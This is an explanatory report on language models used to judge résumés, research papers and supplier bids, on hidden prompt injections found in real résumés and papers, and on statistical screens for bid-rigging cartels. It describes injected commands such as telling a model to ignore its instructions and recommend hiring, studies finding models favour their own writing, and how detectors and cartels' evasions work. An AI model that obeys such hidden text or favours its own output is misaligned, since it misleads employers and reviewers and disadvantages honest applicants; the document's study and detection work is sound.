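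The model reviewers had the whole paper, including the results, so they could judge the strength of the evidence directly. Penalizing hedges would be more reasonable if they had seen only a short summary, because hedges indicate how sure the author is. Macharla Vasu and colleagues didn't ask people to review the rewritten papers, so the experiment can't show whether human reviewers would have been less affected.

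The researchers also compared styles typical of native and non-native English writers, without adding grammatical mistakes, and found little difference in the scores. When they told the models to give style substantial weight, GPT-5.5 favoured the native version 6.8 times as often as the other, so the method could detect such a bias. This is good news for researchers who write correct but plain English.

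Claude Sonnet 4.6 also agreed with human reviewers on the original papers slightly better than the humans agreed with each other, yet it had the strongest preference for confident writing. As with e-rater, close agreement with people on ordinary work did little to reveal the weakness. Macharla Vasu and colleagues recommend testing a model before using it as a reviewer by having it rescore the same papers after they are rewritten in different styles, much as ETS researchers had done with altered essays.

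### Length and AI-written prose

Padding an essay reliably raised its e-rater score, but padding has a less consistent effect on language models. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four models compared summaries of 200 articles, and the longer summary won about 74 per cent of the comparisons that had a winner. The winners were only 13 or 14 words longer on average. This doesn't prove that the models rewarded length, because a longer summary can also include more of the article.

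*Judging the Judges* (2026) tests padding separately from useful detail. When one answer was a padded version of the other, Gemini and Llama models tended to choose the padded one, Claude leaned towards the shorter one, and GPT-4o showed almost no preference. When the shorter answer had been cut off, all of the models usually chose the complete one. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost no length bias in 21 models on a standard set of questions, but warns against assuming the same for other tasks. An institution would therefore have to test its own model with its own rubric.

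A bias towards AI-written prose would matter more, because applicants could exploit it just by using the same model as the institution. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, took 2,245 résumés that people had written before chatbots were common. Several models each wrote a new opening summary for every résumé, and then chose between their own summary and the human one. The researchers measured

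self-preference = share of choices for the model's own summary − share for the human one

Most of the larger models had self-preference values between 67 and 82 per cent after adjustment for measurable differences in writing quality. A model with a value of 82 per cent would choose its own summary about 91 times in 100. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, candidates who used the employer's model were 23 to 60 per cent more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified candidates with human-written summaries.

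The models may have chosen some of these summaries because they were better. Each model wrote its summary after reading the rest of the résumé, while half of the human summaries had 50 words or fewer and some had only a few. Xu and colleagues adjusted for length, tone and similarity to the rest of the résumé, and asked 18 people to judge a sample, but these checks can't capture everything that makes a summary useful. Telling the model to ignore who or what had written the text, or taking a majority vote that included smaller models, reduced the bias by 17 to 63 per cent. The models date from the GPT-4o generation, so the exact figures are probably out of date.

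Records from real conferences give less reason to worry. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, studied more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews, using word patterns to identify AI-assisted text. At ICLR, reviewers who used AI scored human-written papers 0.25 points higher than other reviewers did, and AI-assisted papers 0.63 points higher. This 0.38-point difference seems to reflect paper quality more than favouritism, because AI-assisted reviews were generous to weak papers of every kind and AI-assisted papers were more often weak. When the researchers compared reviews of the same paper, the difference fell to 0.10 points, which could be chance.

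These reviewers were people using AI, often with a different model from the author's, so the result doesn't rule out the narrower bias in the hiring experiment. Other evidence for favouritism in peer review is thin. In a simulation, *LLM-REVal* (2025) found that model reviewers scored AI-written papers above matched human ones. Two human judges then assessed each of the 15 pairs with the largest score gaps. They preferred the human paper in 17 of 30 judgments and the AI paper in 10, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

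When Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4o write whole reviews, it gave almost every paper a 6 or 7 out of 10, whether human reviewers had thought the paper good or bad. When scores are this close, a small gain from confident wording or from random variation between runs could decide which papers pass.

### Supplier proposals in Ohio

The same weakness appears when models compare real bids for government contracts. Supply Chain Now's *AI Is Good at Picking Qualified Suppliers* describes a 2026 study by Finnegan McKinley, Anne Dohmen and Vincent Castillo in the *Journal of Business Logistics*. They had OpenAI's o3, Grok-3-Mini and DeepSeek R1 repeatedly score 123 proposals for 31 complex IT projects that the State of Ohio ran in 2023 and 2024. They then compared the results with experienced procurement staff's scores.

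The models agreed fairly well with the staff, and with their own earlier scores, on whether a bidder met basic requirements, such as holding the right certificates or including the required documents. Their scores varied much more on the qualities that bidders use to stand out, such as past experience, innovation and the work plan. The same model, given the same instructions, could give the same proposal noticeably different marks. Supply Chain Now gives no figures for the variation, so it is hard to tell how often these differences would have changed the winner.

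The account recommends using AI to check the basic requirements and leaving the choice among qualified bidders to people. It also suggests scoring each proposal several times and sending those with inconsistent scores to a human expert. This is an easy way to guard against random variation in the scores, and averaging them would also help. Neither method would correct a bias that appears in every run, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6's tendency to favor confident writing.

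The Ohio study compares how models and people evaluate proposals submitted for human evaluation, so it can't show how bidders would respond to an AI evaluator. Belden, a consultant at UpperEdge, which advises companies on buying technology, argues that suppliers now have good reason to write for both human and machine readers. Belden cites a 2026 survey by the software company Loopio in which 79 per cent of proposal teams had used generative AI, but notes that there is no evidence of large suppliers hiding instructions in their bids.

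Checks on basic requirements may also be easier to game than their consistency suggests, because a model can confirm that a proposal contains the right promise without establishing its practical value. Belden describes a draft contract for a client that had asked for points at which it could leave the project. A language model listed these exits as a significant advantage for the client, but their conditions made them extremely difficult to use, and the contract also restricted the client's ordinary right to cancel.

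## Hidden text found in real résumés and research papers

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, examined 196,682 résumés from hireEZ, a recruitment software company. About 1 per cent contained hidden text that seemed meant to influence a screening system. More than 90 per cent of those cases were concealed keywords rather than commands. Hidden commands have also turned up in research papers, and conferences have written new rules in response.

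### The hireEZ résumés and the two detectors

The résumés came from two sources. HireEZ's system for matching applicants to jobs supplied 83,277 from July 2024 to November 2025 (the matching sample). Employers' applicant tracking systems, which store job applications, supplied 113,405 from July 2019 to December 2025 (the tracking sample).

Zhang and colleagues built two detectors. The first uses simple rules to flag text that is smaller than 4 points, very close in colour to the background, or leaves almost no mark on the page. A language model then classifies each flagged excerpt as an accident or an attempt to manipulate the screener. The second gives a model pictures of the pages and the text that software extracts from the file, and prompts it to identify any extracted text that a person couldn't see.

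The researchers ran both detectors on 62,029 résumés from the matching sample and checked some of the results by hand.

| Result | Résumés | Checked by hand | Contained deliberate hidden text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors flagged it | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| Only the rule-based detector flagged it | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| Only the image-based detector flagged it | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| Neither flagged it | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

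These checks imply that about 86 per cent of the rule-based detector's flags were correct, compared with 93 per cent for the image-based one. The rule-based detector's false positives included decorative lettering and fragments of watermarks. The image-based detector sometimes flagged plainly visible text as hidden. Zhang and colleagues used the rule-based detector for the full count because it cost about a hundredth of a cent per résumé, while the image-based one cost more than a cent.

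It flagged 1.19 per cent of the matching sample and 0.91 per cent of the tracking sample. These are reasonable estimates, but the evidence doesn't quite support calling them lower bounds, as Zhang and colleagues do. About one flag in seven was probably wrong, which lowers the true figure. The check for missed cases covered only 100 unflagged résumés. Even if 3 per cent of all unflagged résumés had contained hidden text, a sample that size would have included none of them about one time in twenty. Outsiders can't repeat the measurement because the résumés are confidential, and hireEZ, which took part in the study, uses both detectors in its own systems.

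### Keywords and commands

Concealed professional content made up 90.5 per cent of the cases in the matching sample and 95.7 per cent in the tracking sample. It was most often a list of skills. Some applicants hid descriptions of work experience or a professional certificate, and others pasted in the job advertisement's requirements word for word.

That leaves roughly 140 résumés with hidden commands, or about one in 1,400. Zhang and colleagues use "prompt injection" for both kinds of hidden text, which makes attempts to command a model seem much more common than they were. Duke University's summary of the study, *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* (Kingery, 2026), even describes the whole 1 per cent as hidden instructions.

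The hidden commands were unsophisticated. About 60 per cent combined several familiar tricks, such as telling the model to ignore its instructions and then to recommend hiring the applicant immediately. Another 28 per cent were plain requests like "Hire Me". None used the near-gibberish strings that security researchers can compute to steer a particular model.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that applicants prefer hidden keywords to hidden commands because keywords are more reliable. Many screening systems sort a résumé into fields such as skills and education, then match those fields against the job requirements. A hidden skill can help at that stage even if no language model reads the résumé, while a command works only if a model processes and follows it. Hiding keywords also predates language-model screening, as applicants in the tracking sample were already doing it in 2019.

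Detectors that look for commands miss most of what applicants hide. The researchers tried three general-purpose detectors on 10,000 résumés, 100 of which contained hidden text. Two of them caught only 5 and 7 of the 100. The third caught 87, but it also flagged nearly all the honest résumés. The comparison can't show how much better the hireEZ detectors are, since the 100 cases were ones that both had already caught. The general-purpose detectors failed because a hidden list of programming tools reads like any other line in a résumé, and only its invisibility distinguishes it. The channel separation that Barach recommends wouldn't help either, because it blocks only commands.

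### A falling share and a rising number

In the tracking sample, the share of résumés with hidden text stayed between 0.6 and 0.8 per cent from late 2019 to late 2023. It rose to about 1.2 per cent in 2024 and fell to 0.67 per cent in the second half of 2025. The share in the matching sample also fell, from around 1.5 per cent in mid-2024 to around 1.0 per cent in late 2025.

Kingery, however, reports that "the numbers rose sevenfold between July 2024 and November 2025". Those are exactly the dates of the matching sample, for which hireEZ knows how many résumés arrived each month. Zhang and colleagues multiplied these totals by the share with hidden text to estimate the number of manipulated résumés, and found that the number grew even as the share declined. Their paper doesn't mention a sevenfold rise, but Kingery's figure probably refers to this estimate. If so, the two accounts agree:

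growth in manipulated résumés = growth in all résumés × (new share ÷ old share)

7 = 10.5 × (1.0 ÷ 1.5)

The total number of résumés would have grown about tenfold, while the average applicant became about a third less likely to hide text. HireEZ has far more manipulated résumés mainly because it has far more résumés. Tianlong Chen, a co-author and hireEZ's former chief AI scientist, told Kingery that the trend "is growing fast", which is true of the number of manipulated résumés but not of how likely applicants are to hide text. By the end of 2025, the share of résumés with hidden text in the tracking sample was back within its pre-2024 range.

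Zhang and colleagues attribute the 2024 rise to publicity about prompt injection, and the later fall to applicants' fear that employers would catch them, but they tested neither explanation. The first fits the data poorly, because nearly all the hidden text in the tracking sample consisted of keywords rather than prompts. A change in the sample's mix of employers or occupations could also have affected the share.

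### Who hid text, and what nobody measured

Technology and media workers accounted for the most cases, 459 across the two samples, but mainly because so many of them applied. Their rates of 1.26 and 1.04 per cent were close to average. Marketing and project management had above-average rates in both samples. Entertainment and real estate appeared to have even higher rates, but these were based on no more than 13 cases each.

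Applicants with master's degrees hid text slightly more often than those with bachelor's degrees: 1.26 per cent against 1.07 per cent in the matching sample, and 1.14 per cent against 0.95 per cent in the tracking sample. The rate for people with PhDs was about half the average, though this rests on 12 people. Entry-level and executive applicants had above-average rates, and managers had the lowest. Rates were also higher in Asia and Europe than in North America. Zhang and colleagues looked at one characteristic at a time, so differences in occupation might explain the differences between degrees. These differences would not help an employer judge an individual, because about 99 per cent of people in almost every large group hid nothing.

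The study doesn't show whether the hidden text got anyone an interview. The résumés came without hiring decisions, and the researchers chose not to test the hidden text on working systems because doing so might have harmed applicants. In laboratory tests, the effect of such text has varied greatly between models.

No one asked the applicants whether they knew the text was there. The researchers inferred intent from the wording and the way it was hidden, but Chen told Kingery that some people may have used templates that already contained hidden text. A template could easily explain a generic request to hire the candidate, but it is less likely to explain requirements copied from a particular job advertisement. The researchers also didn't check whether the hidden claims were true, so some of the hidden text may have listed skills that applicants really had.

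### Instructions to AI reviewers

In July 2025, Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* reported hidden prompts in 17 papers from 14 institutions in eight countries. The papers were on arXiv, a website where researchers post their work before peer review. Six days later, Lin searched for similar phrases and found 18 papers with hidden prompts (*Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, 2025). Ten contained instructions to give a positive review, three to recommend acceptance, and two to do both. The other three contained detailed instructions for the review, including which minor weaknesses to mention.

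As with résumés, people seem to have copied the trick from one another. Seven of the 18 papers used the same two sentences. An NVIDIA researcher had posted them on X in November 2024 after testing their effect on ChatGPT's reviews, according to Techdirt's *Is Including Hidden AI Prompts In Academic Papers Gaming The Peer Review*. The Blog of the APA's *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (2025) describes another author who got the idea from X and added a prompt without consulting the paper's co-authors. A conference rejected the paper for misconduct.

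The 18 papers are a minimum, because a search for stock phrases misses any prompt with unusual wording. Lin's searches of four other preprint sites, which cover fields such as medicine and psychology, found no hidden prompts. A later review, *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), still cites the count of 18. There seems to be no estimate for research papers comparable to the 1 per cent for résumés.

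Some authors admitted fault, and one planned to withdraw the paper. A professor at Waseda University in Japan defended the hidden prompt as a counter to "lazy reviewers" who use AI. Many conferences forbid reviewers to use AI, so by this argument the prompt was a honeypot, a trap that affects only people who break the rules.

Lin rejects this defence because the prompts in all 18 papers requested favourable treatment. A real trap would expose the reviewer without benefiting the author, for instance by telling the model to review a completely different paper. A glowing review would also be weak evidence that a reviewer had used AI, since human reviewers write them too. Lin adds that authors gain if the prompt works and can claim they were testing the reviewers if someone finds it.

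It is easy to write hidden text that exposes AI reviewers without trying to sway their verdict. *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) reports a paper with hidden text asking any AI reviewer to include the phrase "methodically considered" and change nothing else in the review.

### How conferences ruled

The International Conference on Machine Learning drew the same distinction in July 2025. Under its *Publication Ethics*, hiding a prompt to get a favourable review is scientific misconduct, but hiding one to detect AI reviewers is acceptable. Manipulative prompts counted as misconduct even though the conference had forbidden reviewers to use language models. The organisers compared them to bribes, which authors may not offer even though reviewers may not accept them. They found a handful of manipulative prompts in accepted papers, but did not reject the papers because the conference was about a week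 away.

The rules for 2026 were tougher. ICLR classed a hidden prompt as attempted collusion, and also held the reviewer responsible if the prompt produced a favourable AI-written review. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* allows the organisers to reject every submission by an offending paper's authors, even if some of them didn't know about the prompt. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues warned the heads of research groups in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review* that a single offence could get all their papers rejected. This gives senior researchers a strong reason to check what their colleagues submit, but it can also punish people for a line they never saw.

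It is unclear how often the conferences have used these powers. ICLR (2026) reports that it rejected 779 of its 19,525 submissions for breaking rules, some of them for invented references, but it gives no separate figure for hidden prompts.

ICML's organisers themselves hid text in submitted papers to catch reviewers who used AI after agreeing not to. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) explains that every paper sent to reviewers contained an invisible instruction to include two particular phrases in the review. The organisers drew the phrases at random for each paper from a list of 170,000, so a human reviewer was very unlikely to use both by chance. They caught 506 reviewers and rejected 497 papers whose designated reviewers were among them. In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most models followed the instruction more than 80 per cent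 of the time. Hidden text could therefore still influence leading models in early 2026, although a request for a harmless phrase is easier to follow than a demand for full marks.

The NeurIPS conference set a similar trap later that year by hiding text in submissions. According to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), a reviewer who had converted a paper to a Word document saw the hidden text, assumed that the authors had written it, and flagged the paper for rejection. The reviewer withdrew the flag after finding hidden prompts in a second paper. An institution that hides text in submissions can't treat all hidden text as evidence against the applicant.

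### Comparing the page with the extracted text

Hiding text is easy. Chen told Kingery that TikTok and YouTube videos teach people how to do it, and that free templates generate the prompts. Yet only about one résumé in a hundred contained hidden text, whereas nearly all would if the trick worked and every applicant responded as strategic classification assumes. The other applicants may have been honest, afraid of getting caught or unaware of the trick, and the records don't show which. But with so few people using it, an employer has little reason to raise the threshold for everyone when it can deal with the hidden text directly.

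The most direct way to find hidden text is to compare what a person sees with what the software reads. Murray's tool, PhantomLint, first searches a document's extracted text for passages that resemble stock commands. It then makes an image of the part of the page where each passage should appear and reads it with character recognition. Any words in the extracted text that are missing from the image are hidden. The method works regardless of how the words were hidden, and it caught white text, tiny type, text behind pictures and fonts with blank letters.

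PhantomLint found the hidden prompts in all 113 real documents that Murray had collected, 65 of which were CVs. Murray had found most of them by searching the web for phrases much like those on the tool's own list, so the perfect detection rate is less impressive than it looks. On the 3,257 papers that ICML accepted in 2025, PhantomLint raised only three false alarms, but it found no real prompts, although the organisers had reported a handful. The authors may have removed them from the final versions, or the tool may have missed them.

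Because PhantomLint starts by looking for commands, it would probably miss the hidden skills that dominate the hireEZ data. To catch them, an employer would have to compare all the text, as hireEZ's image-based detector does. The employer would also have to use the same extracted text that its evaluator receives, since Murray found that ChatGPT could read text outside a page's boundaries that a common extraction program ignored.

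How an employer responds to hidden text matters as much as how it detects it. If 100,000 people applied and the employer rejected everyone hireEZ's rule-based detector flagged, it would turn away roughly 1,200 applicants, including about 165 who had not hidden anything on purpose. It could instead delete the hidden text, as Barach's filters do, and assess what remained. The employer would not have to decide whether an applicant had meant to cheat, and an honest applicant who was wrongly flagged would usually lose only a watermark or a decorative heading.

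Neither approach affects manipulation that uses visible text. An applicant can put the same keywords in ordinary black type, and a researcher can rewrite a paper to suit an AI reviewer. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* describes an experiment in which repeated revisions to papers' presentation, made in response to an AI reviewer's comments, raised scores by an average of 1.21 points out of ten. The revisions left the scientific evidence unchanged.

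## What procurement records show about screens and bidders' responses

A single rigged bid can easily look innocent, so competition authorities compare the bids in a tender with one another. They have long depended on cartel members who confess in return for leniency, but the OECD background paper *Data Screening Tools in Competition Investigations* (2022) reports that leniency applications fell by 64 per cent worldwide between 2015 and 2020. Interest in screens has grown, and in a 2016 survey 15 of 27 competition authorities said they did some screening. There is good evidence that screens can find cartels that weren't trying to evade them, but much less evidence on how they perform against cartels that are.

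### Two screens on a tender of five bids

Huber and Imhof (2019), in *Machine learning with screens for detecting bid-rigging cartels*, studied four Swiss cartels in road construction. Each cartel first chose which member would win a contract and then agreed on that member's price. The others submitted cover bids, which are higher bids meant to lose. Two measures of the resulting prices turned out to be especially useful:

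coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the bids ÷ average bid

normalised distance = gap between the lowest two bids ÷ average gap between neighbouring bids

The first screen measures how spread out the bids are, and the second measures whether the winning bid stands apart from the rest. Suppose five firms bid for a road contract, once as a cartel and once in competition.

| | Cartel | Competition |
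|---|---|---|
| Bids, in thousands of francs | 1,000; 1,050; 1,060; 1,075; 1,090 | 1,000; 1,050; 1,110; 1,160; 1,220 |
| Coefficient of variation | 34.3 ÷ 1,055 = 3.2% | 87.0 ÷ 1,108 = 7.9% |
| Average in the Swiss data | 3.4% | 8.1% |
| Normalised distance | 50 ÷ 22.5 = 2.2 | 50 ÷ 55 = 0.9 |
| Average in the Swiss data | 2.2 | 1.0 |

In competition, each bid reflects a firm's own costs and its guesses about its rivals. A cover bid only has to lose, so cover bids can sit close together at a safe distance above the winning bid. That distance alone is little evidence of collusion. In both of these tenders the second bid is 5 per cent above the first, and in the Swiss data the typical gap was much the same with and without a cartel. The gap becomes suspicious when the losing bids are much closer to each other than to the winning bid.

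The example also shows how a cartel could evade a screen without giving up anything. Three firms that were going to lose anyway could raise their bids by 50,000, 85,000 and 130,000 francs, which would make the bids in the first tender identical to those in the second. The same firm would still win at the same price. Any screen that uses only the prices in that tender would then give it the same result as the competitive one.

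### Combining screens with machine learning

Huber and Imhof used machine learning to classify 584 tenders, about half of which the cartels had rigged. They gave the programs ten measures of each tender, including the number of bidders and how lopsided the bids were. They trained the programs on three quarters of the tenders and tested them on the rest, repeating this with 100 random splits. Two methods each classified about 84 per cent of the test tenders correctly, a figure rounded up to "more than 84%" in the abstract.

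One of the methods wrongly flagged 15 per cent of the competitive tenders and missed 17 per cent of the rigged ones. Cartels are probably rarer in most markets than in this sample. If one tender in ten were rigged, 1,000 tenders would produce 83 correct flags and 135 false ones. Flagging only tenders with a predicted risk of at least 70 per cent cut false positives to about 10 per cent of competitive tenders, but the programs then missed about 30 per cent of rigged ones. Most flags would still be wrong in the same example, with 70 correct and 90 false.

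Huber and Imhof therefore treat flags as a first step. An authority would next check whether the same firms or region kept appearing in the suspicious tenders, and whether the firms took turns winning.

Switzerland's competition authority used screening to catch a cartel that rigged bids for road contracts in the See-Gaster region, according to the OECD. Two simple screens were inconclusive, possibly because only some firms or tenders were involved. The authority then picked out the most suspicious tenders, looked for firms that often bid in them, checked where those firms worked and tested whether they rotated contracts. It opened an investigation in 2013 and by 2016 had fined eight firms a total of about 5 million francs. This case is more persuasive than an accuracy figure because the authority didn't know in advance which firms had colluded.

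### Accuracy on unfamiliar cartels

Most accuracy figures come from tests in which the model was trained on other contracts from the same cartels. In *Public procurement cartels*, Fazekas, Tóth and colleagues (2025) measured how much this improves accuracy. They matched court records on 73 cartels in seven European countries to contracts awarded between 2004 and 2021. They counted every contract a convicted firm won during the cartel period as rigged, and those it won after the investigation began as competitive. Most of the countries didn't publish losing bids, so the model used signs such as the number of bidders, the use of subcontractors and how close the price was to the buyer's estimate.

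The table gives the results for the main model. The last column shows how often the model gave a randomly chosen cartel contract a higher risk score than a randomly chosen competitive one. Random guessing would do so half the time.

| What the model had to classify | Correct | Competitive contracts wrongly flagged | Cartel contract ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| New contracts from cartels it had seen | 84% | 12% | 90% |
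| Contracts from cartels it had not seen | 72% | 43% | 66% |
| Contracts from a country it had not seen | 69% | 20% | 58% |

When Fazekas and colleagues trained and tested a model on a single cartel, as most earlier studies had done, it was right up to 97 per cent of the time. Their summary figure of 70 to 84 per cent covers tests ranging from unfamiliar countries to familiar cartels. An authority looking for unreported cartels can expect, at best, the accuracy in the second row.

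Even the 69 per cent accuracy in the last row proves little. In some countries nearly all the contracts in the sample were competitive, while in others most were rigged. Someone who knew only which kind was more common in each country, and guessed that every time, would have been right 68 per cent of the time, though the model didn't have that information. The last column is a better guide, and for unfamiliar countries it is not far above chance.

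Fazekas and colleagues also applied the model to 3.3 million contracts and concluded that about a third had gone to firms whose behaviour was potentially collusive. This is hard to accept because the model produces so many false positives. It gave 41 per cent of the contracts a collusion risk of 50 per cent or more, but with unfamiliar cartels it had wrongly flagged 43 per cent of competitive contracts, so it might flag about as many in a market with no cartels. The estimate of a third uses a stricter cutoff, but the same doubt applies. Some of the apparent false positives may also have been collusive, because a firm may go on colluding after an investigation begins.

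### Innocent reasons for close bids

In *Transnational machine learning with screens for flagging bid‐rigging cartels*, Huber, Imhof and Ishii (2022) classified 88 to 97 per cent of tenders correctly when they trained and tested their models on one cartel in Okinawa, Japan. But models trained on Japanese tenders did worse on Swiss ones, and vice versa. The OECD explains that honest Japanese bids were about as close together as rigged Swiss bids.

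The cause seems to be Japanese procurement rules. Hermstrüwer and Imhof, writing in the online publication ProMarket, point out that these rules set upper and lower limits on bids, which keeps honest prices within a narrow range. Firms may also bid close together because they buy the same materials at the same prices. A small spread between bids is therefore suspicious only if it is smaller than honest firms would produce under the same rules.

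Hermstrüwer and Imhof tested models on bids from countries that were not in the training data. The models correctly classified nearly 90 per cent of bids in Finland and over 75 per cent in Sweden and Switzerland. Tenders in all three countries followed similar procedures and were mostly for road contracts. The Finnish figure was only 76 per cent when the model used data from one tender at a time instead of data on each firm across many tenders.

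The models did worse than a coin toss on a cartel that supplied milk to schools in Ohio in the 1980s. Its members mostly divided up the market instead of bidding against each other, so there were few cover bids to find. The models also failed on Brazilian oil contracts, where projects vary so much that even honest bids are far apart. These cartels didn't need to know about the screen to escape it, because they colluded differently from the cartels in the training data.

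### Cartels that know about the screen

A cartel that knows about the screen should be even harder to catch. Researchers measure accuracy using records of cartels that authorities caught, and Fazekas and colleagues acknowledge that more sophisticated cartels may be missing from those records. The firms in older cases also had little reason to disguise their bids from a statistical model. In the 1950s, firms colluding over asphalt contracts in Oklahoma submitted identical bids.

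When Huber and Imhof removed the two best screens in the Swiss study, accuracy fell by only about one percentage point, because the remaining screens carried much of the same information. An authority can therefore manage without those two screens. However, a cartel would not necessarily have to defeat each screen separately, because they all use the same few prices. A cartel that rearranges its cover bids, as in the worked example, changes most of the screens at once.

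Cartels may also be able to test their bids in advance. Huber and Imhof suggest that an authority with no data on past cases could use the model they estimated from Swiss cases. A cartel could use the same model to try different cover bids until the predicted risk was low.

Fazekas and colleagues expect accuracy to drift as firms adapt, and they recommend regularly retraining screens on the results of new investigations. They argue that this would still reduce collusion, because many ways of escaping a screen require cartel members to lower their prices or contact each other more often, which creates more evidence. This holds for screens that use the winning price, but less so for screens that use cover bids, which cartel members have to coordinate anyway.

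Retraining is also slow, because a model can learn a new bid-rigging method only after somebody has caught a cartel using it. The See-Gaster firms rigged bids from 2002 to 2009, and the authority fined them in 2016. A model trained on such decisions could not have learned their methods until seven years after the rigging ended.

### Auctions in which close bids are missing

If cartels evade screens that flag close bids, their bids should be further apart than honest firms' bids. *Robust Screens for Noncompetitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions* (Chassang, Kawai and colleagues, 2022) reports this pattern in Japan, where few losing bids were just above the winning bid.

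Ortner and colleagues examined about 400 auctions held in the Japanese city of Tsuchiura between 2007 and 2009. Half had five or more bidders, so some losing bids would normally come close to the winning bid, but hardly any did. Few winning bids were close to the reserve price, either. Earlier research had found evidence of collusion in these auctions. Ortner and colleagues suggest that the firms were avoiding the patterns authorities look for, though they call this evidence only "suggestive".

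The gap is suspicious even without that explanation because, as in Kawai and Nakabayashi's test, a firm that never wins narrowly could profitably charge more. An honest firm should eventually notice this, but a cartel member may forgo the extra profit because the cartel chose its price.

Chassang and colleagues turned this into a test that is valid regardless of what the firms know about one another. Ortner and colleagues class it as a safe test. An authority that also tested for too many close bids would leave a cartel less room to adjust. The missing bids were more common where winning prices were high. Among firms that were investigated, they were more common before the investigation than after it.

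This is fairly good evidence of collusion but much weaker evidence of adaptation. A cartel might keep its cover bids well above the winning bid just to make sure its chosen firm wins. Another paper by members of the same team shows that the pattern can also arise when a mediator coordinates the cartel's bids. Neither explanation requires the firms to know about a screen. To show adaptation, researchers would need to know when the firms learned of a screen and whether the gap appeared afterwards. The letters that Kawai and Nakabayashi sent to suspected firms allow that before-and-after comparison, but the Tsuchiura records don't.

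Milder gaps, at least, can also have innocent explanations. With only a few auctions, close bids may be missing by chance. The test assumes that firms maximize profit, but an honest firm may add a fixed percentage to its costs without checking whether it could charge more. Chassang and colleagues say only that "extreme forms" of the pattern are inconsistent with competition, so an authority has to consider how large the gap is and how many auctions it covers.

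Similar adaptation appears in merger review. Ortner and colleagues cite two studies that found an unusual number of deals just below the size at which authorities examine them more closely. The adaptation is easy to see because the threshold is fixed and public. But firms may avoid review even when a merger is harmless, since review takes time and incurs legal fees. A cartel that spaces out its bids has no such innocent reason, though it is harder to detect because most screens have no public threshold.

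### Why authorities keep screens secret

Many authorities don't announce that they use screens, and those that do rarely explain how their screens work. The OECD says they fear that cartels would adjust their bids to escape detection. Others publicize their screens, hoping that the risk of being caught will persuade firms to stop colluding or to confess. The Swiss authority is among the more open. Its contribution to the OECD's *Data Screening Tools for Competition Investigations* (2022) explains that rigged bids tend to vary less than competitive ones and that the authority uses the coefficient of variation to look for them.

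Keeping an investigation secret is easier to justify than keeping the screening method secret. Huber and Imhof note that an authority can calculate its screens from official bid records without contacting the firms, which might destroy evidence if alerted. Hiding the method protects less because academic papers describe most of the screens in detail, and the OECD thinks cartels may already be adapting to them. But a cartel can't learn from these papers which screens a particular authority uses or where it sets its thresholds.

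The OECD also points out that a cartel can raise its prices slowly to look less suspicious, but it earns less in the meantime, and to be completely safe it would have to leave prices at the competitive level. This trade-off applies to screens that use winning prices or profits, but not to those that use losing bids.

Secrecy keeps outsiders from knowing whether the screens work. The OECD concludes that their real success "is not known and cannot be easily estimated". South Korea has published more than most. Its screening system, launched in 2006, gave so many tenders high scores that officials struggled to decide which to investigate. The authority had improved the system by 2018, and 13 of the 16 cases it pursued with the system's help between 2007 and 2021 came in 2018 or later. That is still a small number for a country that screens tens of thousands of contracts a year. If the system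 had been secret, it might have kept producing useless flags without anyone outside knowing.

The Korean authority has also disclosed some of the factors that raise a tender's score. One is a large number of bids above the estimated price, and the Japanese firms turned to similar bids after receiving letters. Publishing several screens may therefore be less risky than publishing one, when changing bids to avoid one screen makes another more likely to flag them.

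Keeping a screen secret can also be unfair to the firms. Most authorities use a screen only to decide where to look, then search for direct evidence, such as messages between firms. If the screen is used as evidence, the OECD says, the accused should be able to challenge its assumptions, which would arguably require access to the code and data. A similar problem arose in a 2013 merger case, when the European Commission blocked UPS's purchase of a rival delivery company, relying on a different economic model from the one it had shown UPS. The courts annulled the decision because UPS might have defended itself better if it had seen the model the Commission used.

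### Software that reads bids

Price screens examine only the prices in bids, but some authorities also compare the text. The OECD describes a Brazilian system, Cérebro, that looks for similar wording in rival bids and for clues in the properties of the files. In 2022 Singapore's competition authority was designing software to score how similar the sentences in suspicious bids were, so that investigators wouldn't have to compare long documents by hand.

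Careless cartels can leave clues in their bids. In a Brazilian tender for fire protection at 33 public bodies, two supposed rivals gave the same email address. The procurement office noticed and found a person who worked for both firms. The competition authority then traced the companies that had bid alongside them and ran price screens on the whole group. A judge found the results convincing enough to authorise searches, and raids on 14 companies produced evidence that firms had exchanged sensitive information. When the OECD described the case in 2022, the final decision was still pending.

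Chatbots may make text comparison less reliable. A cartel can ask one to write each member's bid in different words, which removes the shared phrases that investigators look for. Honest rivals who use the same chatbot may also produce similar sentences, which would add false positives. File properties and shared addresses would still help investigators, at least until cartels became more careful.

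Few public records describe AI that judges the merit of bids. In the United States, the better-known federal tools help officials check bidders but leave the decisions to those officials. The Army's DORA program collects the records that a contracting officer needs to decide whether a firm is fit to receive a contract. The Department of Homeland Security has tested AI that finds relevant reports on a firm's past work. Polished writing helps a bidder less when the software reads government records about the firm rather than its proposal.

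The British Cabinet Office's procurement note on AI, first issued in 2024, does not prohibit suppliers from using AI to write their tenders, and compares it to hiring a bid writer. It suggests that buyers ask suppliers whether they used AI, without letting the answer affect the score. It also advises buyers to make proportionate checks on whether a supplier can deliver what it promises. This is sensible because buyers need tenders to be accurate, whether a person or a chatbot writes them. But the checks take time, and buyers may have more tenders to check because AI makes them easier to write.

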